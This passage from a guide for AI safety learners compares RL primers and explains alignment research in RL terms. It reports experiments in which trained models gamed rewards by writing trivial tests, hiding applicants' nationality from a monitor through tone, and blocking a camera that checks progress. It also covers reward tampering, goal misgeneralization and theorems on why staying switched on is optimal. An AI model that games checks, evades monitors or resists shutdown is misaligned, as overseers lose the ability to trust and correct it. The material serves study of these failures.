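Here N(s) is the number of visits to the state and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action there. Suppose an agent has reached the same state 100 times. It ran a search 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and asked the user a question 10 times, with an average of 0.5. With c = 0.5, the search scores 0.71 and the question 0.84, so the agent asks the question, because it knows less about how well that works. The rule depends on returning to the same state, which happens often in a board game but seldom in free text. This may be one reason why language-model primers don't teach it, although language-model agents still have to decide when to try actions they know less about.

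Lambert writes that discounting may become relevant for agents because their calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. With γ = 0.9 per call, a success on the third call is worth 0.81 at the start and one on the sixth only 0.59, so training favours direct routes. Discounting can also discourage caution. If a check raises the chance of success from 85% to 90% but takes one more call, the discounted value of checking is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is less than 0.85, so training would teach the model to skip the check. Someone who has only seen γ set to 1 would have no reason to look for this effect.

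### How agent training brings the older ideas back

In chapter 13, Lambert describes multi-step tool use as "closer to classic RL", because the reward arrives only after a series of actions. He explains that trainers exclude tool output from the loss, since the model did not write it. This is the practical counterpart of the step in the policy gradient derivation where the transition terms drop out. But the chapter doesn't explain how to divide the final reward among the calls. Cui and colleagues' survey has a similar gap. It contrasts agents with single-step RLHF, then gives the standard GRPO formula, which assigns the same advantage to every token of a response.

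Researchers have proposed several ways to give individual steps their own credit. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and add a second comparison between steps. When different attempts reach the same state, the method compares the discounted rewards that followed each action there. In the database example, suppose four attempts query the quotes first. One then lists the tables and succeeds, while the other three guess at another table and fail. Ignoring the discount, the average reward from that point is 0.25, so listing the tables gets +0.75 and each guess gets −0.25, before rescaling.

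The method doesn't need a value network, so it avoids most of the extra computing resources. But it depends on attempts passing through the same states, which is more likely in a small text game than on the open web. It also still gives credit to a mistaken first call when the attempt succeeds by luck, although the discount gives more credit to attempts that succeeded sooner.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a learned judge of individual steps. Its agent works with a simulated partner on programming and web design, and has to ask questions to find out what the partner wants. During training, the judge has access to the reference solution and the agent does not, which makes it easier for the judge to assess whether a question was useful. This design is hard to understand without knowing about partial observation, because it relies on the judge and the agent having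 different information.

Off-policy correction has come back for practical reasons. According to Lambert, a reasoning model may need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer, and tool calls add more delays. If a trainer waits for the slowest answer in each batch, most of the GPUs sit idle. Many systems therefore generate new answers while they update the model, so an answer may come from an outdated version of the model.

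Trainers also differ in how often they reuse a batch. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch. Tülu 3 used four rounds of updates for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. TOPR, an off-policy method that Lambert describes, applies no correction to answers with a positive reward and limits the probability ratio to between 0 and 1 for those with a negative one. An old bad answer that the current model would hardly ever give therefore has little influence on the update. All of these methods tolerate moderately outdated data, whereas Q-learning can in principle use experience from any source. A classical primer also explains that learning this way can become unstable when a neural network stores the values.

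Work on exploration and planning for agents is less settled. Cui and colleagues describe SAND, a method that has the model compare several candidate actions before choosing one. It is designed for agents that commit too early to a poor action because their training showed them too few alternatives. They also report research in which planning before every action used a lot of compute and made performance worse on long tasks, but never planning limited performance too, so the researchers trained models to decide when to plan. These methods mostly have the model reason in words about what might happen, while planning in classical reinforcement learning uses an explicit model of the environment. Knowing the classical approach makes it easier to ask whether the language model's predictions are any good.

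### Books that join the two traditions

Several texts now cover both traditions. One is *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, which Kevin Murphy, a Google DeepMind researcher and author of widely used machine learning textbooks, first posted in December 2024 and has revised since. It includes value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, partial observation, exploration and RL for language models, covering nearly every row of the coverage table. But Murphy writes compactly and for readers comfortable with mathematics, so his overview works better as a second book or a reference than as a first course.

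Ghoshana Bista's *Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (August 2026) is closer to a course. Readers need some probability, linear algebra, calculus and programming, but no RL. The first three chapters cover Markov decision processes, partial observation, dynamic programming and TD learning in about 48 pages, compared with the three pages of general RL in Lambert's third chapter. They include exercises and Python code for running value iteration and Q-learning in a small grid world. Bista also warns about common mistakes, such as confusing reward with value, or assuming that guarantees for small tables of values still hold for neural networks.

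Bista advises readers interested in language models to read chapters 1 to 11, then the two chapters on RLHF and reasoning models, then those on implementation and evaluation. This is a good order for someone who wants the foundations, but it skips chapters 12 to 18, which include planning with a model, learning from fixed datasets and safe RL. A safety learner should add at least the chapters on planning and safe RL. The running examples come from drones and communication networks, so readers have to work out how they apply to tool-using models. The book is also new, so readers have had little time to find errors, and Bista describes some of the code as sketches rather than finished programs.

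*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) approaches RL from the language-model side. It has a general introduction to RL before the chapters on PPO, DPO and other training methods, and includes a comparison of on-policy and off-policy learning and advice on tuning λ. The introduction is about 12 pages long, which is longer than Lambert's but still too short to replace practice with small environments.

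Of these books, Bista's does the most to fill the gap for a beginner, provided the reader works through the early exercises. The three-call example is a good test of whether the reader has learned the material. A learner who can write a small program that estimates the three values from repeated attempts, and then explain why changing λ flips the credit for the first call, understands the part of classical RL that agent training uses most.

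## Can a safety learner follow alignment research with these primers alone?

A reader who knows only Lambert's book can follow most recent experiments on misbehaving language models, but will get stuck in much of the theory behind them. Five lines of alignment research show where this happens. Each depends on a definition or theorem in RL terms, so the reader needs to know those terms well enough to use them. Lambert defines the Q-function and the discount factor in a glossary, and mentions inverse RL and partial observation in a chapter on preferences, which is enough to recognise the terms but not to follow a proof that uses them.

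### Reward hacks that take several steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that stops models from learning reward hacks that need more than one step, such as writing a weak test now in order to pass it later. They claim that it works even if nobody can recognise the hack. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and it differs from ordinary RL in what counts towards each action. Ordinary RL favours the action with the highest expected return (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). MONA keeps only the reward for the current step, r₀, and favours the action with the highest

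r₀ + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what happens next.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and the second reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the two methods lead to different choices.

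| First step | Reward plus approval for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total under ordinary RL | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL teaches the model to write trivial tests, because they make the second reward easy to earn, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. In a GRPO group with one attempt of each kind, the trivial tests would get an advantage of +0.15 under ordinary RL and −0.10 under MONA, before any rescaling. MONA still trains the second step on that step's reward, so the model also learns to write code that passes the tests.

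The overseer in this example only needs to rate thorough tests a little higher than trivial ones, and doesn't need to know about the trick. If the overseer rated the trivial tests 0.9, MONA would reinforce them too. MONA therefore doesn't protect against hacks that fit into a single step.

Ordinary RL would also favour thorough tests if the discount factor γ were below 0.4, because 0.8 + 0.5γ would then be more than 0.6 + γ. MONA sets γ to 0 and relies on the approval for foresight. Readers of Lambert's book have mostly seen γ applied to tokens and set to 1, but in MONA a step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives, so it is usually a whole turn. A reader who set γ to 0 in token-level code would train only the last token of each answer.

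### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the code. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, the tests became so simple that poor code could pass them. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it otherwise solved these problems too well for RL to improve it much. The result is evidence that RL can teach a model to write weak tests, but not of how often this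 happens in normal training.

The second environment used loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

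Ordinary RL taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, a nationality the data favoured, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

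A mistake in one run casts doubt on the idea that the monitor's penalty drove the model to hide nationality. The researchers gave the penalty the wrong sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With invented step counts, an agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps earns 0.90, while an agent that takes 30 steps to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole earns 1.70. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA did not. Adding noise to the overseer's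 predictions made MONA less reliable at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without bringing back the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment where they wrongly expected ordinary RL to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning auctions cheaply. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signalling through the size of their bids, but went back to bidding up to their limits. RL therefore does not always find a profitable multi-step strategy.

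### How much of MONA can a primer reader follow?

A reader of Lambert's book can understand how MONA trains a model, because the method is close to RLHF. It turns a long task into a series of bandit problems in which somebody scores each response on its own. The reader will find it harder to see why the method is necessary, because the hack it prevents is reinforced only when a later reward counts towards an earlier action.

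The same gap makes one of the experiments hard to interpret. The researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with an observed result. They had a frozen copy of the model complete each loan decision, then used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The hack came back because the model could now earn approval by writing a summary that steered the frozen copy. The approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good rather than on how it turned out. A reader who has learned that more accurate rewards are better would probably expect the opposite.

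The proofs about MONA require more knowledge of classical RL. One assumes that the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, and uses the Bellman optimality condition to show that MONA then finds an optimal policy. Another takes the approval from an expert's value function. It uses the policy improvement theorem, which shows that choosing the best action now and following the expert afterward is at least as good as following the expert throughout. Lambert's book does not teach policy improvement.

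These proofs help explain a drawback of MONA. Few overseers can predict the value of every action, so the method gives up good strategies that people don't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they considered MONA "probably unnecessary" for systems at the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. That advice depends on people still being able to detect reward hacking and correct it before it does serious harm.

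### Tampering with the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward process. They distinguish between changing the reward function and changing the information that function receives. A coding agent that edits its checker does the first, and the grid agent that blocks the camera does the second. They claim that the right design principles can keep both kinds of tampering from benefiting the agent.

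An agent that works over many steps can get more reward by editing its checker than by working honestly. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while editing the checker earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every step after that. Without discounting, editing gives more total reward in any task of three or more steps. In an endless task, it gives more if the discount factor γ is above 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for actions, states and rewards and arrows from causes to effects. In these diagrams, an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts. Farquhar and colleagues use this rule from the same line of work to prove their main theorem. Under ordinary RL, one such path runs from the edit through the altered checker to the next step's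 reward. MONA removes this path by not counting later rewards. A path through the overseer's approval remains, so the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are.

Lambert's book doesn't teach these diagrams, but the main difficulty is thinking of the checker as part of the state, so that an action can change the checker for later steps. A reader who remembers only chapter 3's setup, with no state transitions and a fixed reward, will not see how tampering is possible.

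### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2021) claims that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from capability misgeneralization, where the agent becomes incompetent.

A hypothetical customer-service agent earns a reward of 1 for refunding the right order. In training, customers only ask about their latest order, so a policy that always refunds the latest order earns full reward, as does one that refunds whatever order the customer names. After release, only 30% of requests concern the latest order. The policy that always refunds the latest order still looks up accounts and carries out refunds correctly, but it refunds the wrong order 70% of the time.

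The training data in this example does not distinguish between the two policies. The reward function is correct, so this is not reward hacking. If a GRPO group contained attempts of both kinds, they would all earn 1 and all the advantages would be zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this kind of problem arises when the training environment is not diverse enough, or when something that correlates with the intended goal in training stops correlating with it later.

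Readers of Lambert's book can follow all of this, because the definition uses only a policy, a reward and a change in the situations the policy meets. Langosco and colleagues also compare the problem with inverse RL, where many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Lambert describes inverse RL as learning a reward function from an agent's behaviour, which is enough to understand the comparison.

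Later discussions of the idea need more background. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting how the world will respond and how much reward will follow. If its reward predictions are biased, better predictions of the world can make the outcome worse, because the policy becomes more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The paper uses "reward model" for the part of the policy that predicts reward, whereas in Lambert's book it means a separate network that scores the policy's outputs. A reader who confuses the two will think the argument is about faulty preference data.

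*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the distinction between capability and goals, applying it to agents that set their own targets and plan how to reach them. According to the paper, teaching such an agent to reject targets it can't reach helps with failures of both capability and goals, because the agent has to know its own abilities to judge a target, and it then pursues fewer bad targets. Evaluating this claim requires some knowledge of model-based planning, and Lambert's book has no section on it.

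### Why staying switched on is often optimal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in many environments where an agent can be shut down. They were responding to sceptics who had argued that the fear of intelligent agents seeking power projects human instincts onto machines, and their proof makes no assumption about instincts.

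A small example shows the idea. A robot can switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway. From the hallway, it can enter one of three rooms, where it then stays. Each of the five states gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for every step spent there. Switching off is optimal only if

reward for off > (1 − γ) × reward for hallway + γ × reward for the best room

The hallway's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.75, so staying on is optimal for a fraction 0.5 + 0.25γ of reward functions.

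| Discount factor γ | Share of reward functions for which staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| Close to 1 | 75% |

With γ = 0, the robot compares only the off state and the hallway, so neither has an advantage. A higher γ gives the future more weight, so the three rooms matter more. This shows why shortening an agent's horizon, as MONA does, can reduce the incentive to keep options open.

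Lambert's readers will get stuck at the definition of power:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return from state s under the best possible policy for R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent didn't choose its starting state, and the factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average per step. In the example, POWER is 0.5 in the off state and 0.75 in the hallway.

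The step from V to V* is the one a reader can't make with a language-model primer alone. PPO's value network predicts how well the current policy will do, and it changes during training. V* doesn't depend on any trained policy, and each possible reward function has its own V*. Lambert mentions the optimal value function in a parenthesis, but none of the algorithms he teaches computes it. Discounting is also a problem, because at γ = 1, the usual setting in RLHF, the return in the robot example is infinite and the formula's leading factor is zero, so the formula is meaningful only as a limit.

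### Do the power-seeking theorems apply to trained networks?

The theorems are about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the extension to learned policies to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) takes a step in this direction by dropping the requirement of optimality. It covers decision procedures that one can redirect from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. In the robot example with γ close to 1, if a set of rewards makes switching off the best choice, swapping the off state's reward with that of any of the three rooms makes staying on the best choice. More reward settings therefore favour staying on than switching off, and this kind of counting doesn't require a perfect optimiser.

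The extension still depends on a condition. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner writes that the prediction holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The customer-service agent that refunds the latest order fails this condition once customers ask about older orders. Turner became a prominent critic of assuming that the condition holds, arguing in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which does not necessarily produce a network that aims at reward.

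Counting reward functions also doesn't give the probability that developers will choose a dangerous one, because developers don't pick rewards at random. If a designer rewards the robot only for being off, switching off is optimal. Turner and colleagues similarly note that a distribution concentrated on such a reward gives the shutdown state the highest POWER. The theorems are good evidence that power-seeking could be useful for many goals, but weak evidence about what any particular language model will do.

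### Agents that don't know the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about a robot that has to find out what a person wants. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises it as a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is the human's reward. The paper's main claim is that the best behaviour includes the human teaching and the robot learning, whereas ordinary inverse RL assumes that the human does the task as well as possible. Teaching can mean doing the task less well. For example, a driving instructor who exaggerates a turn drives worse for a moment, but the student learns more from it.

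Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the game by reducing it to a partially observable Markov decision process with one agent. The human's reward function is the hidden part of the state, and the robot's actions can reveal more about it. Lambert's readers will get lost here, but RLHF gives them a useful comparison. It treats the reward model's scores as correct, so the policy gains nothing from asking what people want unless the reward model happens to reward questions.

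*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies the same idea to shutdown and is much easier to read. A robot believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the plan and waits, the human will switch it off only if the plan is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

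The advantage of waiting depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it is better than acting only if e is below 40%. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human might stop it by mistake. A reader needs only expected values to follow this argument. The survey describes related work on inverse reward design, which treats the reward somebody wrote as evidence of the reward they intended. Someone who has read Lambert's chapter on over-optimization can understand that idea too.

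### How much RL does current safety work need?

The table sorts these works and some recent ones by how much classical RL a reader needs. The boundaries are judgement calls, and in many papers the introduction belongs in one row and the appendix in another.

| Classical RL needed | Examples | What to learn besides Lambert's book |
|---|---|---|
| None | Persona vectors, OpenAI's study of monitoring a model's reasoning, METR's time horizons | Statistics and experimental design |
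| A few ideas | Goal misgeneralization, MONA's experiments, the incentive to tamper with rewards, credit assignment for agents | States and transitions, rewards over several steps, discounting |
| The whole framework | MONA's proofs, the power-seeking theorems, cooperative inverse RL | Optimal policies, Bellman equations, policy improvement, partial observation |

Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Lambert covers them in chapter 17, and understanding them takes some linear algebra but no knowledge of value functions. The same is true of much other work on what models have learned or how to catch them misbehaving, so a primer reader may know more RL than these papers require.

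Readers are most likely to misunderstand works in the middle row, because all the terms look familiar. Anyone who has read about PPO has seen "step", "value" and "reward model", but these terms can mean something different in a paper about agents. Readers of works in the bottom row can usually tell that they are missing something, because they come across unfamiliar symbols.

### Does the older theory still matter?

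Some researchers and learners doubt that the bottom row is worth the effort. Language models have already learned from human text before RL begins, and a theorem about optimal policies for arbitrary reward functions seems only distantly related to how developers train them.

Anthropic's study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks strongly supports this view, because telling the models that cheating was acceptable reduced their wider misbehaviour without changing the rewards. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that, although MONA removes RL's incentive for multi-step hacks, a model might still pursue them because of a character it acquired in some other way.

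But developers now train these models on long tasks, where actions affect later steps. The loan experiment also tested the older theory on a language model. Analysing the incentives was enough to predict that ordinary RL would favour a hidden signal between the two steps and that MONA would not. The researchers found both results with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Both views help explain the same experiment. The rewards explain why the model passed on the applicant's nationality, and its earlier training probably explains why it did so through tone instead of naming the country. A researcher who knew only the theory would have missed the form of the hack, and one who knew only about language models might not have looked for a connection between the steps. The evidence is limited because the task had only two steps and the researchers designed it so that the hack would increase the reward. The experiment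 is enough to reject the claim that the theory no longer applies to language models, but it doesn't show how well the theory predicts their behaviour in long, realistic tasks.

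## What do safety training programmes and experienced researchers advise?

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London bootcamp for people who want to do technical safety work. It spends one of its five weeks on RL, starting with classical RL and moving on to RLHF. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, covers RLHF in one short session and skips classical RL. The programmes have different aims, and ARENA's participants mostly write code while BlueDot's read and discuss.

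### The RL week at ARENA

Newcomers to RL can apply to ARENA. For the round that began on 5 October 2026, it asked for good Python skills and some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also said there would be about eight hours of preparatory work on topics such as PyTorch.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, a listing of ARENA's RL material, has four parts: an introduction to RL, Q-learning and DQN, PPO, and RLHF. The first three are classical RL. Participants learn to build DQN and PPO agents, and to implement RLHF on top of someone else's PPO program.

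The table shows how the topics have changed. The first row comes from lecture slides, the next two from ARENA's reports on finished rounds, and the last from its call for applicants.

| Round | Classical RL | RL for language models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Bandits, Markov decision processes, tabular learning, SARSA, Q-learning, DQN, policy gradient | None in these slides |
| January 2026 | Fundamentals, Gym environments, policy gradient, PPO, deep Q-learning | RLHF, fine-tuning |
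| June 2026 | The same | RLHF, RLVR, fine-tuning |
| October 2026 | Fundamentals, Gym environments, policy gradient, PPO | RLHF, RLVR, GRPO, LoRA |

(SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the best one available. LoRA, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added weights.)

Between January and June 2026, ARENA added RLVR to its list of topics without dropping any classical ones. The October list is the first of the three 2026 lists to omit Q-learning. ARENA may have cut the topic, but a call for applicants is only a rough guide to what a programme teaches, and ARENA says the structure will stay broadly the same. The RL week is due to start on 19 October. If Q-learning has been cut, participants will still learn about value functions through PPO, but they will lose the main example of an algorithm that can learn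 from old data.

Adding topics to a five-day week also leaves less time for each. After the June round, about ten of ARENA's 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, particularly in RL. ARENA does not blame the new RLVR material, and the older syllabus may have felt rushed too.

David Quarel, ARENA's head teaching assistant, wrote the RLVR material and gave the 2023 lectures. Learners can download the slides from Quarel's *Reinforcement Learning: ARENA*, but he warns them not to trust the PPO slides, which he never used in class. ARENA's current exercises are a safer choice for self-study. They are free, and ARENA runs a Slack group for people working through them alone.

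### Courses that teach RLHF without classical RL

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours per unit, then discuss the material with about eight others in a two-hour video meeting.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers RLHF in a session called "Teaching AI right from wrong", which has 35 minutes of set material. One item describes a coding mistake at OpenAI in 2019 that reversed the sign of the reward. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it. The others are a simple technical explanation of RLHF and a piece on its problems as a safety method.

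*Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's earlier AI Alignment course was devoted to the subject and set 2 hours and 20 minutes of material, four times as much. It included a general introduction to RLHF and Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by written principles. Both are now optional. The old unit also included *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a research survey that is not on the new list.

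BlueDot now spends less time on RLHF. Language-model material has not displaced classical RL there, because the older course had no unit on classical RL either. *Template Session Plans* (2024), BlueDot's guide for discussion leaders, has one unit on RLHF, followed by scalable oversight and interpretability.

BlueDot says a two-hour introductory course gives applicants enough background. It expects them to know that "the reward function for neural networks is optimized through gradient descent", which is a loose way to put it. Pretraining minimises a loss, not a reward function, and a trainer can calculate directly how the loss changes with each parameter. The trainer can't do this with a person's rating or a passed test, which is why RL needs the policy gradient. Someone who starts from BlueDot's sentence could read the policy gradient derivation in Lambert's book without seeing what problem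 it solves.

Other introductory courses also treat RL as background. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, begins with neural networks, transformers and backpropagation. RLHF appears later, in a week on the gap between the goals people intend and the ones they specify. Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, ethics and society has its RL primer in Appendix C, after an appendix on utility functions.

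This makes sense for readers who need to know what RLHF is and why it can fail, but it does not prepare them to run or debug RLHF. For that, they need something like the ARENA week or one of the primers.

### What does MATS ask for?

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot names it as a next step after its course. In recent rounds, MATS has described its ideal applicant, without mentioning RL, as someone who has some research experience and knows the field about as well as a graduate of BlueDot's alignment course.

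Individual mentors set further tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend up to about 20 hours on a small interpretability problem and write up the result. An applicant could do this well without having trained a model by RL. A mentor who works on reward hacking or agent training may want much more RL experience, so applicants should read the mentor's description before choosing an RL book.

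### Should theory come first?

Joshua Achiam, who wrote *Spinning Up* at OpenAI, recommended the classical order in an accompanying 2018 essay. He advised learners to study the necessary mathematics and deep learning, then the main concepts of RL, and then write the algorithms themselves. He suggested starting with the plain policy gradient and DQN before moving on to PPO, and said that simple versions take only a few hundred lines each. Achiam was writing for people who wanted to become deep RL researchers, which is not the goal of many safety learners. ARENA's order is similar, but it gets to language models within the week.

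Others, such as Patel, start with language models. Ivison (2025), in *"Modern" RL for LMs*, a guest lecture at the University of Washington, assumes only a basic grasp of RL and a rough idea of what a language model is. The lecture covers policy gradients, PPO, GRPO and the current tricks for using them with language models. But it was an ungraded extra in a course with its own regular content, so it is not evidence that a lecture like this can replace that content.

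In his 2025 guide, Nanda goes further and tells newcomers to interpretability to spend at most about a month on the basics, then start small projects and learn the rest as they need it. RL theory matters less in interpretability than in work on agents, but his reason for the advice applies more widely. People who wait until they feel ready can spend many months reading and never find out whether they are good at research.

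Lambert takes a middle position. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* reviews Markov decision processes, returns and value functions before deriving the policy gradient, so he thinks his students need some of the classical framework. But he does not require the classical sources he lists, so a newcomer following his advice can start with language models and use those sources to fill gaps. Wolfe likewise wrote his overview as a starting point, with links to more detail.

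The disagreement is partly about whether learners can tell when they need more theory. They will notice unfamiliar symbols, but they can easily miss a familiar word used in a new sense, so learning theory on demand works less well for papers on agents. A few days of classical RL at the start would prevent many of these misreadings and take far less time than a full textbook.

### Is RLHF "barely RL"?

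In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RLHF is "just barely RL". He imagined training AlphaGo the same way. People would pick the better-looking of two board positions, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the program would train to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to fail because a position can look good to people without leading to a win, and because the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The real AlphaGo trained on wins and losses, so it could keep improving until it beat the best human players.

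He was therefore criticising the reward, not the algorithm. He still thought RLHF was useful, because people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. DeepSeek's R1, released five months later, addressed part of his criticism. Its training used a maths checker, whose output is closer to the result of a Go game than to an opinion about a position.

Karpathy also criticised that kind of training in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, comparing learning from a final result to sucking supervision through a straw. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. Training applies that verdict to every token, including the mistakes in an answer that happened to be right. This is the credit assignment problem from the database example.

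Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, made a deeper objection on the same podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to predict what people would say, not what will happen in the world when they act. In his view, they have no real goal and, once in use, do not learn from what happens to them. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, and doubts that imitating human text is a good place to start. A common reply is that imitation gives RL a useful starting point. R1-Zero is some evidence for this, since its RL training depended on the pretrained model already solving some problems.

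Turing Post's *AI 101*, a popular guide to RL, draws on Sutton and Karpathy for where RL should go next. Neither was advising safety learners, and whether RLHF is called RL matters less to those learners than the reasons behind the label. RLHF is RL by the standard of Sutton's textbook, which has a chapter on bandits. Karpathy's first complaint is a reason to study how reward models fail. His second, like Sutton's, is a reason to study problems in which actions have consequences.

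How long a learner's knowledge stays useful also depends on how this dispute is resolved. If Sutton is right and language models give way to agents that learn from experience, much of what a learner knows about GRPO will lose its value, while value functions and exploration will matter more. If he is wrong, classical RL will still help with agents built on language models. Someone planning a long career can fairly easily make time to learn classical RL as a hedge, but this is harder for someone whose first project starts next month.

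### Do the courses work?

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 at the beginning and end of each round. The table gives the averages from the January 2026 round (29 participants) and the June round (26 participants).

| Skill | January, before and after | June, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RL overall | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Core concepts, such as Bellman equations | 6.2 → 9.1 | 4.0 → 8.1 |
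| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Implementing RLHF with a ready-made PPO | Not reported | 4.6 → 8.5 |

Participants felt they had learned a lot. In June they rated themselves much higher on particular tasks than on RL as a whole, which is sensible after one week.

In June, participants arrived more confident about implementing RLHF than about building a DQN or PPO agent or understanding the core concepts. Many had probably met RL through language models first. But the RLHF question also describes an easier task, because participants would start with a working PPO program.

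The scores cannot show whether adding RLVR improved the course. The gains on particular skills were larger in June, but participants then started with lower scores and had more room to improve. Someone who starts at 6.1 can gain at most 3.9 points, which is less than the average DQN gain in June. ARENA's January participants also included more software engineers, while those in June had more academic experience and had to cope with a crowded office and heatwaves in rooms without air conditioning.

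Self-ratings are also weaker evidence than a test. A participant who rates herself 8 for building a PPO agent might still fail to find a sign error in one. ARENA asked people afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. Most of the June group thought theirs were about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. These answers help a little in judging the "before" ratings but not the "after" ratings, where overconfidence would matter most.

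Of the 27 people who started ARENA's June round, 26 finished. ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants with a coding test and interviews, and gave them teachers, partners and housing, so this high completion rate is almost no guide to how many people finish Lambert's book or Sutton and Barto's alone. The job figures are equally poor evidence, because the six participants who had full-time safety positions lined up by the end all had their offers before the course began.

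ARENA's June participants estimated that learning the RL material equally well on their own would have taken them 3.3 weeks, the longest for any week of the programme. At 40 hours a week, that is about 130 hours, or around four months for someone with eight hours a week to spare. It would probably take longer without the research background that many of these participants had. One participant said ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed. People who need that structure and motivation may benefit more from finding a study partner than from choosing the right primer.

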